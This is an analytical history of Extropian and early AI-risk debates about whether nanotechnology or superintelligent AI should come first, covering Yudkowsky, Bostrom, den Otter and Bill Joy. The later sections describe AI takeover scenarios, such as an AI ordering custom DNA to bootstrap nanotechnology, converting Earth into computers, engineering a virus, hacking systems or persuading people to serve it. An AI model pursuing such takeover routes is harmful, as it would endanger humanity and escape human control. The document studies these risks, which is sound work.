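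Nick Bostrom mostly agreed with Yudkowsky. In *Re: Goo prophylaxis*, Bostrom (1997) called the belief that an effective defence must be possible "blind faith". A few days later, in *Goo prophylaxis:consensus*, Bostrom (1997) suggested that the list might nearly agree on four points: somebody would eventually develop nanotechnology; only a global immune system would work as a defence; without one, all life on Earth would soon be extinct if everybody could make their own nanotechnology; and a nanotechnological power with no ethical scruples would gain more than it lost by eliminating its competitors.

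Members of the list did not agree. Sandberg (1997), in *Re: Goo prophylaxis:consensus*, rejected the second and third points. On whether a local immune system could work, CurtAdams (1997) replied, "Mine works quite nicely." But hardly anyone designs germs to defeat the human immune system. The next day Bostrom joked that he had wanted a consensus of the wise, meaning people who mostly agreed with him. He also narrowed the claims, leaving open whether a local system could stop grey goo and predicting the end of human life rather than all life.

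By January 1999 Sandberg was working on a proper analysis with a colleague, Henrik Öhrström. Their early results suggested that the question was much trickier than the debate had made it seem, because effective attack goo and effective immune systems both looked hard to build (Sandberg, *Re: Major Technologies*, 1999). This position was better informed than either side's in 1997, but it did not justify certainty about the outcome. Sandberg and Yudkowsky were still debating the future in January 2026, by then about AI, in an online meeting covered by Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026).

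### From individual lives to extinction

The goo debate changed what Yudkowsky thought was at stake, as he wrote about ten years later in an autobiographical essay, *Raised in Technophilia*. As a boy he had read books that defended technology against people who wanted to ban or regulate it, and he grew up suspicious of anyone who brought up risks. Then, in 1997 or 1998 by his recollection, he noticed fellow enthusiasts saying foolish things about how easily people would manage nanotechnology. They spoke of unassailable diamond walls when programmers could not even secure computer networks, where they controlled every one and zero. Until then he had thought that "only individual lives were at stake", but during the argument he realized that intelligent life itself might not survive.

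The messages from August 1997 contain the same arguments about diamond and nuclear weapons, so his memory seems reliable. In them, he proposed moving everyone off the Earth, into separate space colonies, before releasing nanotechnology. He did not yet propose a race. By March 1999 he had decided that without some kind of superhuman intelligence very soon "we're dead meat", and he gave humanity at most a 30 per cent chance. He was writing to a list member called den Otter, who mainly wanted to survive in person and who answered, "Not all of us anyway" (den Otter, 1999, *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*).

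In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky criticizes how he responded to the danger of nanotechnology. He had wanted to build AI first even before he feared nanotechnology. When he wrote to Marc Andreessen in 1996, his reason was that better minds could invent nanotechnology. Once he believed that nanotechnology might kill everyone, he decided to go "full steam ahead on AI", which he had been planning to do anyway. He wrote that the new belief should have made him reconsider his other plans, including the one for AI. Because the new argument supported a plan he already had, it should be examined closely, though it could still be right.

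### Why nanowar looked more likely than nuclear war

People had owned nuclear weapons for half a century without destroying the world, but Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology would be different because so many people would have it. In August 1997 he wrote that if three or four powers had nanotechnology, the world might be about as stable as it was already. If more than a hundred did, it would be as if each of them owned a nuclear arsenal, and "We'd be doomed."

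Yudkowsky (1999) gave a fuller explanation two years later in *Re: IA vs. AI*. He argued that only two countries had enough nuclear weapons to damage the planet, so they balanced each other. Building an arsenal took so much time and money that other countries could see it coming, and because the two main arsenals had grown gradually, each side could always answer an attack with a roughly equal one. Nuclear weapons also do not copy themselves. With mature nanotechnology, he argued, one person in a laboratory could go from a single working device to a complete arsenal in hours. Nobody could count on seeing the threat in time, and everyone would have a reason to strike first. Yudkowsky suggested that nanotechnology might also make nuclear weapons easier to build, by producing fusion bombs that needed little uranium. Brown (1999), in *RE: Nanotech Arms Race*, agreed that nanotechnology had huge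 destructive potential.

This argument depends heavily on how fast nanotechnology would develop. Yudkowsky expected engineers to develop nearly everything Drexler had written about within a year of the first assembler. Carl Feynman (1997, in *Goo prophylaxis*) disagreed, arguing that a machine made of soft material can build things only slightly stiffer than itself. Engineers would have to work up from something like nylon through Kevlar, quartz and sapphire to diamond, and each step would take thousands of "genius-years", so nobody could do it alone and in secret. By the time anyone had diamond weapons, the world would have years of experience in fighting with weaker ones. Forste (1997, in the same source) added that the first crude replicators would probably be easy to counter.

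Billy Brown, a list member, thought both outcomes were possible. Brown (1999) argued in *RE: Major Technologies* that a sudden breakthrough would be very dangerous if software could already design complicated machines by itself. Whoever first used the new technology militarily would have a lead of a few weeks, and the likely result was a short arms race and a war with few survivors. If the design software and the first primitive assemblers developed together, governments would have time to adjust and a good chance of avoiding war. On Brown's account, the case for hurrying AI applies mainly to a sudden breakthrough. Laboratories have since moved towards strong nanotechnology slowly and in small steps, which looks much more like Feynman's picture.

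Not everyone who shared the fear wanted AI to resolve it. Bostrom hoped that most of the world would form a single coalition, which would make the remaining states either cooperate or give up their military power. In a later message to the same thread, Bostrom (1997) was replying to Hal Finney, a programmer who had warned against pre-emptive strikes. Finney feared that a power that began by destroying its rivals would be unable to stop and would become a tyranny interested only in conquest. Bostrom agreed that this was a danger and thought it another reason to make sure that no totalitarian state got there first.

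### The Plan to Singularity

On 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky, then 20, published his own solution in a book-length document, *The Plan to Singularity*. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) defined success as the existence of at least one superhuman mind with enough power to prevent catastrophe, and failure as anything that destroyed all intelligent life in the Solar System. A war that killed billions but left survivors would "probably count as at least a partial failure".

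He called his method "navigation". A navigator estimates how each possible action would change the probabilities of different futures and chooses the action with the best results overall. They may therefore work towards an unlikely future if effort would make it much more likely.

To see which technologies were worth the effort, Yudkowsky estimated how far away each one was in 2000. He gave each a "Current Rate No Singularity" (CRNS) date, which is when it would arrive at the present pace if none of the others came first. The date for uploading, for example, assumes that nobody has assemblers to help scan a brain. Yudkowsky did not expect all the dates to come true, because if nanotechnology arrived in 2010, the later dates would no longer apply.

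Yudkowsky based his estimate of when nanotechnology would arrive on Drexler's prediction of 2015, which *Wired* had quoted in 1995, and adjusted it for later developments. He gave a 95 per cent chance that nanotechnology would arrive between 2002 and 2020 and a 65 per cent chance that it would arrive between 2007 and 2015, with 2012 as the midpoint. He then moved the midpoint to "2010, or earlier" because of reported breakthroughs and large new investments, though most of that money went to ordinary nanoscale science.

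In the table below, the dates are Yudkowsky's. The last column divides the years remaining in 2000 by the ten years available.

| Technology | CRNS date | Speed-up needed to arrive by 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong nanotechnology | about 2010 | none |
| Adults with brains altered for greater rationality | 2015 | 1.5 times |
| Headbands that link a mind to a computer | 2020 | 2 times |
| AI | 2020 | 2 times |
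| People modified as children, once old enough to contribute | 2030 | 3 times |
| Uploading | 2040 | 4 times |
| Uploading for nearly everyone | 2060 | 6 times |

Uploading would clearly come later than AI on these figures, and so would the modified children, who would need time to grow up however much anyone spent on them. But AI is not clearly the fastest route, since the headbands have the same date and the altered adults come five years sooner.

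Yudkowsky's second consideration was how easily people could speed up each technology. He thought AI had a large advantage because a few programmers could start at once on ordinary computers. He guessed that $100,000 would start the project and $300,000 would fund two programmers for at least three years. They would release the basic design as open-source software so that volunteers would do much of the testing. Companies would then join in because the first products would help programmers write and debug software, and information technology accounted for half of American capital spending. He hoped that AI would grow as quickly as the web had. By July 2000 he thought a small private team might be able to build AI, and most of the plan for starting an industry was obsolete.

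Yudkowsky had other reasons to prefer AI to enhanced people. In July 1999 he argued that human minds are messy, that they did not evolve to survive major alterations, and that an enhanced person would be more likely to go insane than an AI built to be altered. Adults with improved rationality might be unusually hard to corrupt, but he saw only a "fringe probability" that a government would hand power to them. He still wanted to use intelligence augmentation to produce better AI researchers. These reasons are more debatable than the thirty-year gap between nanotechnology and uploading, so his preference for AI over enhancing people with headbands was much less well supported than his preference for AI over uploading.

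Yudkowsky aimed to finish a seed AI between 2005 and 2010. His original estimates imply a 17.5 per cent chance of nanotechnology before 2007 and a 97.5 per cent chance by 2020, if the probability outside his ranges is split evenly between earlier and later dates. AI developed at the normal pace would therefore almost certainly arrive after nanotechnology. He then moved the midpoint of his nanotechnology estimate to 2010, which gave an AI finished that year only about an even chance of arriving first. This helps explain why he preferred 2005.

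Yudkowsky called the dates "best guesses" and did not explain where most of them came from. His forecast of war was vaguer still. He expected organisations to develop nanotechnology for military use as fast as they could, use it for blackmail or attack, and face rebels and hackers trying to seize it. But he found it hard to picture how the disaster would unfold. To judge whether Feynman or Brown was right, he needed to know what stages nanotechnology would pass through and what weapons each would allow, and he could find no account of either.

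### A choice between two actions

Yudkowsky illustrated navigation with invented numbers. One action leads to nanowar with a probability of 30 per cent and to a Singularity with a probability of 50 per cent. Another leads to nanowar with a probability of 20 per cent and to a Singularity with a probability of 45 per cent. To compare them, multiply the probability of each future by its value and add up the results. Suppose that nanowar is worth 0, a Singularity is worth 1, and every other future is worth *v*:

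First action: (0.30 × 0) + (0.50 × 1) + (0.20 × *v*) = 0.50 + 0.20*v*

Second action: (0.20 × 0) + (0.45 × 1) + (0.35 × *v*) = 0.45 + 0.35*v*

The second action is better if 0.15*v* is more than 0.05, that is, if *v* is more than one third. Someone who thinks an ordinary future without a Singularity is at least half as good as one with it should therefore choose the second action, accepting a slightly lower chance of a Singularity in return for less risk of war.

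Yudkowsky wrote that human life as we know it ends either when we blow ourselves up or when we invent better minds. On that view the other futures only postpone the outcome, and *v* is the chance that they eventually lead to a Singularity. If that chance is 30 per cent, the figure he gave in 1999 for humanity's prospects, the first action scores 0.56 and the second 0.555. His rule for such near-ties was that if small changes in the estimates would change the advice, navigation is the wrong tool for the decision. He also said that he had never done the arithmetic, and that getting the quantities right to within a factor of ten was enough.

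The same reasoning helps explain how he could race towards a superhuman AI he did not trust. In 1999 he put the chance that such an AI would be benevolent at 50 per cent, and said that on some days it felt more like 10. If a Singularity is good only half the time, it is worth 0.5 instead of 1. But if the other futures also end in a Singularity that is good half the time, *v* falls by half as well, and the choice between the two actions does not change. The odds of benevolence would matter much more to someone who believed that waiting could improve them, because that person would value the extra time.

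### If nanotechnology came first

Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology might well arrive before AI, so the Plan included several fallbacks, one of which was to build survival stations in space. The stations would have to support people indefinitely, allow them to grow into a reasonably large society, exist before military nanotechnology did, and be out of the line of fire. Engineers could not build them without nanotechnology, but they could do much of the design work early to shorten the time between the first assembler and the first launch.

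The survival stations show most clearly how far he had moved from the movement's original aim. He wanted people to do everything possible to save the six billion then alive, but "the survival of individuals, including ourselves, must be secondary." He meant this as a rule for dividing the project's resources and did not expect the two goals to conflict directly very often. He reasoned that if any intelligent life survived in the Solar System, somebody would eventually write an AI and there would still be a Singularity. That would not save a person who had joined the Extropians to avoid dying and was not on a station.

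Yudkowsky had more hope for a "brute-force" seed AI. Assemblers should make extremely powerful computers possible, and a program might make up for a lack of intelligence by using that power to search through far more possibilities. His example was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. He believed that it examined two billion moves a second to Kasparov's two, which would make it about a billionth as smart. (The real figure was about 200 million.) If programmers wrote the AI in advance, they could run it as soon as the computers existed, and he considered this the single most effective preparation for nanotechnology. In March 2000 he put the minimum at 10¹⁷ operations a second, but said that he probably needed 10²¹, enough for a mind with a hundred times human capacity running at a hundred times human speed. He asked people trying to prevent nanowar to hold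 it off for at least a couple of years after such computers were invented.

The next option was emergency brain enhancement. Surgeons or machines would attach tiny devices to a volunteer's neurons to try to produce someone clever enough to write the brute-force AI or find another way out. Yudkowsky acknowledged that machines able to work safely inside a living brain are much harder to make than weapons that work in the open air, so the weapons would probably come first. The volunteer would have to cut corners on safety or rely on the goodwill of whoever controlled the technology.

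He also planned for a nuclear war, which he thought the mere prospect of nanotechnology might set off. He thought humanity would probably survive, perhaps in Australia, and be in the same position ten or fifty years later. The Plan therefore proposed storing what researchers knew about AI and computers somewhere a war was unlikely to reach, so that AI would have a better start next time.

### The case against racing

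Den Otter argued with Yudkowsky about this for more than a year. In *Re: IA vs. AI* (July 1999), den Otter pointed out that Yudkowsky then expected nanotechnology in 2015 and AI in 2020, and argued that five years was ample time for nanotechnology to wipe out civilisation if it was as dangerous as Yudkowsky believed. Den Otter also thought superhuman AI was a much greater threat, because people could hide from nanotechnology, fight it, or use it to escape into space, but could do none of these with a superhuman AI.

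A week later den Otter added that even a full nuclear war would leave most people alive, whereas a hostile AI "would kill *everyone*", and called the fifty years without a nuclear war "a pretty good precedent". That record is not that reassuring, because even if the risk of such a war were 1 per cent a year, there would be a 60 per cent chance of getting through fifty years without one.

Yudkowsky argued that AI and nanotechnology were equally destructive as weapons, but that an AI could have a conscience. In *Re: Active shields* (January 2001), he gave a simpler reason for wanting AI first. Humanity would have to deal with superhuman intelligence sooner or later. If nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive both, because even a successful active shield against nanotechnology could not make an AI friendly. If a benevolent superhuman mind came first, they would face only one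 risk.

Suppose humanity has a 70 per cent chance of surviving nanotechnology and a 50 per cent chance of building a benevolent AI. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity survives both 35 per cent of the time. If AI comes first, it survives 50 per cent of the time, provided that a benevolent AI can then make nanotechnology safe. This comparison assumes that the AI is equally likely to be benevolent in either order. If the extra time before AI raised the chance of benevolence to 75 per cent, putting nanotechnology first would be slightly better, with a 52.5 per cent chance of survival. In his messages to den Otter, Yudkowsky treated the odds of benevolence as more or less fixed and gave little reason for doing so.

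Den Otter wanted to slow AI down. Yudkowsky replied that "you can't steer a car by selectively shooting out the tires", and that delaying AI would also hold up work on intelligence augmentation and on the motives of AIs, while nanotechnology carried on. Den Otter said that if death was the likely outcome anyway, ten more years of life were worth having. Yudkowsky calculated that ten more years for six billion people would add only about 1 per cent to all the years human beings had ever lived, and remarked that den Otter was calculating for one person. They wanted different things, so better estimates of when the technologies would arrive would not have settled their disagreement. In the same message, Yudkowsky went well beyond putting the species first, writing that it was not his job to care whether humanity survived.

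Another option was to slow nanotechnology down. In September 1999 Edwin Evans suggested that governments might ban assemblers (quoted in Yudkowsky 1999, *Principle of Nonsuppression*). He thought development took so much money and organisation that a ban by a few countries could be quite effective. Yudkowsky objected that people who tried to suppress each other's technologies might be so busy with sabotage that goo or insane AIs destroyed them all. He also warned that a ban might leave Iraq, rather than the United States, with nanotechnology, or drive AI projects into secrecy, where nobody outside could correct their mistakes. These are real difficulties, but the race argument leaves out Evans's point about the scale of development. Yudkowsky feared a lone attacker with a finished assembler, while building the first one would take a large organisation, which is much easier for a government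 to find.

Den Otter proposed that a group of people upload themselves at the same moment, so that none could dominate the rest. He recommended getting rich first, since the technology would be expensive. Yudkowsky considered the plan hopeless. He put den Otter's chance of being among the first six uploads at 1 per cent, and called that extremely optimistic. His extremely pessimistic figure for a benevolent AI was 10 per cent, so he concluded that working on AI was ten times better. Den Otter replied that the group could have 6,000 members instead of six, and that nobody would willingly get into a machine that killed its passengers 90 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky said that den Otter had not offered any better odds. The two figures also measured different things, because 1 per cent was the chance of one person getting a place and 10 per cent was the chance of a good outcome for everybody.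 Yudkowsky did not accept this distinction, since he thought there was effectively no chance that some people would survive the Singularity as themselves while the rest died.

In March 2000, Yudkowsky argued in *Otter vs. Yudkowsky* that den Otter should support AI even for selfish reasons. He described a "Sysop", an AI that would let everyone upload and improve themselves but stop them from harming one another. He thought a seed AI with such instructions was realistically possible before 2015, unlike uploading a thousand people together.

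Den Otter (2000), in *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, called superhuman AI "Russian roulette" and would accept it only as a last resort, for instance if grey goo was already eating the planet. The Sysop would have to stay more powerful than everyone it protected, so nobody could stop it if a glitch changed its goals. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: Keeping AI at bay*, quoted an April 2001 message to the list in which Eugene Leitl argued that AIs that were fast, powerful and growing exponentially, with agendas of their own, would be dangerous whatever they wanted.

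## Why did AI come to be seen as the greater danger?

Yudkowsky had wanted AI to come before strong nanotechnology, partly because he believed that a mind far more intelligent than ours would also be morally better. He gave up that belief between 2000 and 2003. Without it, a superhuman AI no longer seemed an obvious way to prevent nanowar, and might itself kill everyone. Strong nanotechnology gradually came to be seen as one of the things a dangerous AI might invent.

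### The belief that intelligence brings goodness

At eleven, Yudkowsky expected to spend his life working on nanotechnology. In 1996 he came across the idea of an intelligence explosion and decided that nanotechnology would be "only a tool" that greater intelligence produced, as he recalls in *My Childhood Death Spiral*. When somebody objected that intelligent people are not always good people, he thought they were refusing to accept how much intelligence matters. He reasoned that he had worked out his own ethics by thinking, and that nobody could explain the Prisoner's Dilemma, a puzzle about cooperation, to a chimpanzee, so he concluded that superintelligence would bring "supermorality" with it. The chimpanzee example is decent evidence that ethics requires some intelligence, but it doesn't show that intelligence is enough to make someone ethical.

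By 1997 he had a more formal argument, which he reconstructs in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. Suppose there is a probability *p* that life has no meaning, so that every outcome is worth 0. The expected value of building a superintelligence is then

(*p* × 0) + (1 − *p*) × (its value if life has a meaning)

If life has no meaning, every action has zero value, so that possibility cannot affect which action is best, and we may as well act as if life has a meaning. Philosophers have failed to agree on that meaning in 2,500 years, so we should build a superintelligence to find it. Anyone who objects that the machine would wipe us out must believe either that wiping us out is right, in which case the machine would be correct, or that nothing is right or wrong, in which case building it can't be wrong.

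This leaves out a third case, in which there is a right thing to do and the machine works out what it is but does something else. Yudkowsky had assumed, without noticing, that any mind that discovered what it should do would have to do it.

The same assumption may explain why he told den Otter in 1999 that a superhuman AI might well not be benevolent, yet still wanted to build one. An AI could do what was right without being benevolent toward humans, if the right thing turned out not to include them. That would hardly reassure someone who had joined the movement to avoid dying.

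### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky changed his view in stages. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) treated good behaviour as something programmers would have to design. A "Friendly" AI would benefit people and not harm them, however powerful it became. He thought getting a particular decision right was the easy part. The programmers also had to build an AI that wanted to learn what was friendly and, probably harder still, was able to learn it.

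He compared the work to building a toll bridge. A careful accountant assumes that half the expected traffic will turn up, while a careful engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy trucks. The engineer's caution meant preparing for an AI that went from roughly human ability to superintelligence within weeks or hours, had its own nanotechnology, and left no chance to correct a serious mistake.

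Even so, he was fairly relaxed. He expected the work on friendliness to take at most a tenth as many programmer-hours as the rest of the AI. He discussed a sceptic's example in which an AI asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, turns the Solar System into computers and kills everyone. He answered that we all know this would be unfriendly, so an AI that fully understood our judgements would know it too. He later wrote in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that in 2001 he had regarded friendliness as a precaution. At the time, he still doubted that a superintelligence could devote itself to something as pointless as making paperclips.

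He lost that doubt while writing a science-fiction story in which a physical effect forced a particular outcome without any mind planning it. He already knew of two other things that produce very unlikely results, human intelligence and natural selection. The third example helped him see what they had in common. All three were what he called optimisation processes, meaning anything that steers the future into a small part of the range of possible futures, whether or not those futures are good.

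He then reexamined his 1997 design and concluded that it would certainly have wiped out humanity. As far as the design made sense at all, the AI would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. Presumably it would have done this to prepare for a goal it had not yet found.

*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* dates Eliezer Yudkowsky's change of mind to late 2002. Until then, he writes, he had accepted that nanotechnology could kill everyone but had thought the intelligence explosion could not go wrong, because the resulting AI would be too intelligent to be "corrupted or lost". He decided that he was not ready to write an AI and had to say so, which was embarrassing in a field where people respected working code. He had previously justified tolerating the risk by pointing to rivals and deadlines, but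 he now thought that even the best available project would not save anyone if it was not good enough.

The dates are approximate. Yudkowsky and Ruby place the last step in 2003 in *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*. A commenter on *My Naturalistic Awakening* remembered most of the change happening about a year earlier than Yudkowsky did. Yudkowsky wrote these accounts around 2008 and admitted that he could hardly bear to reread his writing from the period of the change. But the 2001 book supports his description of a halfway stage.

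### Intelligence and goals

A simple planning machine shows why intelligence and goals can vary separately. One part predicts the outcome of each action the machine could take, and another, called the utility function, scores every outcome. The machine takes the action whose predicted outcome scores highest. Better predictions make it more capable, but they don't change which outcomes score highly. Chess programs work roughly like this. If a programmer reversed the scoring so that getting checkmated counted as a win, the same program would search just as skilfully for ways to lose. Bostrom later gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the idea that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.

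Some of Yudkowsky's readers thought he had gone too far. One of them, Roko, denied that every mind maximises a utility function. He gave the example of a program that switches for ever between two states, A and B, and argued that if it preferred A, it would stay there. Another reader, Shane, replied that a utility function could give its top score to the whole history in which A and B alternate. Roko answered that, by that method, anything maximises something. I think Roko was right, but the case for danger needs only that people could build some very capable machine with a harmful goal.

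People who believe in objective moral truths raise a deeper objection. If an AI can work out mathematical facts, which nobody can see or touch, perhaps it can work out moral facts in the same way. The usual reply is that knowing a fact is different from caring about it. We know that natural selection shaped us to leave descendants, yet very few of us try to have as many children as possible. The objection succeeds only if moral knowledge motivates every mind that has it, including minds built quite unlike ours. Some philosophers think that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right must have some motive to do it, but a machine could predict our moral judgements perfectly without making any of its own.

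So the thesis is probably true as a claim about what is possible, but it is little help in estimating how likely a harmful goal is. Developers today train a large network and get whatever goals, if any, the training produces, rather than writing a utility function themselves. How often those goals are harmful, and whether anyone would notice in time, are questions for experiment.

### Bill Joy's proposal to give all of it up

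Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, thought that racing to develop any of these technologies was a mistake. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in *Wired* in April, Joy (2000) grouped nanotechnology with genetic engineering and robotics, in which he included intelligent machines. He feared all three because their products could copy themselves and because a small group could make them using knowledge alone, without the rare materials and large plants that nuclear weapons require.

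Joy had read and enjoyed *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s, but physicists later persuaded him that nanotechnology might never work. In the summer of 1999, a physicist he trusted told him that circuits made of single molecules were now practical. Joy concluded that computers could be a million times more powerful by 2030 and that the breakthrough to assemblers was "quite likely within the next 20 years". The second conclusion had much less support than the first, because a molecule that works as a switch cannot build anything. No one had made an assembler by 2026.

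He considered two ways out and rejected both. Moving into space would abandon most people, and the danger might follow those who left. Active shields, which would work as an immune system for the whole biosphere, could attack the biosphere itself, making them as dangerous as the things they were meant to stop. He proposed relinquishment instead, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the search for certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the unilateral American decision to give up biological weapons, followed by the 1972 and 1993 treaties on biological and chemical weapons. He wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale, in laboratories and online, and an oath for scientists like the one doctors take. He admitted that companies would resist, because these technologies, unlike nuclear weapons, were mainly commercial.

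Joy also addressed the transhumanists' original hope, writing that we should not pursue "near immortality" without considering how much doing so raises the risk of extinction.

The biological weapons treaty is a less encouraging precedent than he suggested. It has never had a formal inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it. Countries also gave up little by renouncing biological weapons, which have few peaceful uses, whereas a country that renounced assemblers would give up the hope of cell repair.

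A month later, the engineer Tihamer Toth-Fejel replied in defence of nanotechnology in *Why the future needs Bill Joy* (Toth-Fejel, 2000). He had first heard about cell-sized robots from Drexler at a party in 1978 and thought they were science fiction. When *Engines of Creation* eventually convinced him, he spent months depressed about grey goo. He recovered when he and others looked into how to design grey goo. Nobody had built a machine that could copy itself from raw materials in the half century since von Neumann described one, and a machine that could do so in the wild would be even harder to build. If engineers ever managed it, he thought they could fairly easily store its instructions in a form that made mutation impossible.

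This works well against accidents but wouldn't stop somebody who wants to build a weapon, and by 2000 the Extropians had been worrying mainly about weapons for several years.

Toth-Fejel argued that if we come to understand intelligence well enough to give it to machines, we will also know how to increase our own, so people need not fall behind. Like Vinge, he assumed that engineers must understand a mind to build one, and that assumption has turned out to be wrong.

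Yudkowsky objected to Joy's use of the word "we". He wrote in 2001 that if humanity could agree to give up AI, it could more easily agree to end world hunger. He argued that a ban by most countries would leave AI to the rest, and that as computers got cheaper, small factions and eventually a single programmer in a basement would be able to build it. He wanted anyone who hoped to stop progress in computing to get rid of nuclear weapons first, as a test case.

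Joy and Yudkowsky both expected small groups to be the hardest to control. For AI, this has been wrong so far. The strongest systems come from a few large companies whose enormous data centres are difficult to hide. Relinquishing AI therefore looks somewhat easier to enforce than either expected, though the companies and governments involved also have much more to lose from it.

### Bostrom's argument about order

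Nick Bostrom also doubted that bans would work, but he thought people could influence which technology came first. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he called this "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them.

At this point he still ranked nanotechnology as the greater threat. His list of ways intelligent life might suddenly end, arranged roughly by probability, began with the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, followed by nuclear war, the possibility that we are living in a computer simulation and somebody turns it off, and a badly programmed superintelligence. He put the total chance of an existential disaster at no less than 25 per cent. He thought a destructive replicator would be much easier to make than a defence against one, so there would be a dangerous period before the defence was ready. If a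 country with assemblers refused controls during that period, he was willing to see other countries use force against it.

Superintelligence could shorten the wait for defences against nanotechnology by speeding up work on them, and it could advise governments in the meantime. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. We would have to face the dangers of superintelligence sooner or later, so Bostrom wanted it early. In January 2001, Yudkowsky had given much the same reason for wanting AI first.

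Bostrom made an exception for uploading. If it is important that the first superintelligence be an uploaded person, nanotechnology might need to come first, because it would make scanning a brain much easier.

Bostrom repeated the argument in 2014 in *Superintelligence*, a whole book about the danger from AI, which had earlier been one paragraph in a list. He accepted that superintelligence might be the riskiest technology of all, but held that it could still be right to want it before nanotechnology. He said this depends on superintelligence being about equally risky whenever it arrives. If people would use extra years to learn how to give an AI the right goals, a delay could be worth more than the protection from nanotechnology that an earlier superintelligence would provide.

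We can work out how much more. Let *a* be the chance that AI is well aligned (has goals that are good for us) if it comes first, let *b* be the chance if it comes after nanotechnology, and let *s* be the chance that humanity survives nanotechnology without its help. Assume, generously, that a well-aligned AI makes nanotechnology completely safe. Nanotechnology first is then the better order if

*s* × *b* > *a*

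With *s* at 70 per cent, *b* has to be at least 1.43 times as large as *a*.

| Chance of alignment if AI comes first | Chance needed if AI comes second |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 50% | 71% |
| 80% | impossible (it would have to exceed 100%) |

Someone who thinks alignment will probably succeed should want AI first, almost regardless of what a delay would bring. But for someone who gives alignment a 10 per cent chance, a delay is worthwhile even if it raises that chance by only about four percentage points. This is why the same argument could be a strong reason for Yudkowsky to hurry in 2000 and a much weaker one after 2002. By then he had stopped believing that an intelligent AI would automatically have good goals, and had decided that he did not yet know how to give it such goals.

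Nanotechnology might also make *b* smaller than *a*. Assemblers should produce extremely powerful computers, and Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that more computing power makes AI easier to build without making it easier to align. When computers are barely fast enough, only very good researchers can create an AI, and they are the people most likely to understand the danger. With far more power, an ordinary programmer could do it, perhaps by letting programs mutate and compete until an intelligent one appeared, a method he thought would make good goals harder to ensure. If a single machine had a thousand times the power of a human brain, somebody might even create an AI by accident. He guessed that we might survive ten leading projects with such machines, but not a hundred.

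A year earlier, in *The Plan to Singularity*, he had been counting on the same computers to run his brute-force AI.

AI has become very capable using vast numbers of ordinary silicon chips, without needing molecular computers, while assemblers remain theoretical. Bostrom and Yudkowsky wanted AI to come before advanced nanotechnology, and they seem to be getting that order. It will protect people only if the AI is aligned, and building AI first does not ensure that.

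### From rival to tool

Once AI looked likely to come first, nanotechnology became part of predictions about what an AI would do next. In an early example, Yudkowsky wrote in *Creating Friendly AI* that an AI able to solve the protein folding problem (predicting a protein's shape from its sequence) could order custom DNA from one commercial laboratory, have another turn it into protein, and obtain nanotechnology as soon as the parcels arrived.

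A friendly AI would deliver everything the Extropians had hoped for. Yudkowsky imagined it spreading tiny machines across the Earth and letting each person choose either to upload and receive a six-billionth of the Solar System or to stay behind as they were. Nobody would have to be rich, because the AI would not care about money.

An AI with the wrong goals would also have nanotechnology. The encyclopedia entry *Nick Bostrom* describes his example of an AI told to calculate pi, which might use nanotechnology to cover the Earth's surface with factories within days, because more computers can calculate more digits. Harming people is not part of this AI's goal, but nanotechnology would let it act that quickly and leave it with no further use for us.

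Part of the 2001 story has now been fairly tested. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem of predicting the shapes of single proteins, and companies had already been selling custom DNA for years. Drexler's kind of nanotechnology did not follow. Yudkowsky could reply that he meant a superhuman intelligence, which would go beyond predicting shapes and design proteins that work together as machines. That is true, but it means the remaining steps were much larger than his sentence suggested.

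### Does the danger depend on nanotechnology?

Many people who reject the case for AI risk point to its use of nanotechnology. They find the argument fairly reasonable until it describes an AI that orders proteins by mail, uses them to build nanotechnology, and kills everyone. Yudkowsky was still describing a version of this scenario in 2022.

Some critics doubt that the machines are possible. Yudkowsky usually replies that living cells already contain molecular machines, and that calculations like Drexler's give good reason to expect much stronger ones. This argument better supports the possibility of such machines in general than that of any particular weapon. A replicator that consumes whatever it touches would be much simpler than, for example, one that finds and destroys only computer chips.

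Other critics accept that the machines are possible but deny that an AI could develop them by thinking alone. Published results on the behaviour of matter at this scale come from different laboratories with different equipment, and are consistent with many accounts of what would happen in a new device. A superintelligence could list those accounts, but it would need experiments to find out which was true. It would also need a long series of intermediate tools, and hands or robots to make them. I find this objection the most convincing. It applies equally to Drexler's fast AI engineers, who would still have to wait for cells to grow.

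The economist Robin Hanson questioned more broadly whether a small group could get far ahead of the world by improving its own tools, in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky collected in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents, years ahead of everyone else. If any small group could do this, Engelbart's should have, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that powerful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought the two cases differed in how quickly a project's results feed back into its own ability. Engelbart's software left the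 team's brains as they were, whereas an AI could improve its own ability to make improvements. An AI might therefore think through problems much faster than Engelbart's team, but it would still have to wait for its experiments.

Defenders reply more simply that nanotechnology was only ever an example. Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 that an AI vastly more intelligent than us would probably not need it. Such an AI might make money, persuade people to work for it, break into computer systems or design a disease. The takeover story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he published with Nate Soares in 2025, centers on an engineered virus. We can't predict which method a much more intelligent AI would choose, just as a weak chess player can't predict which moves a grandmaster will use to win.

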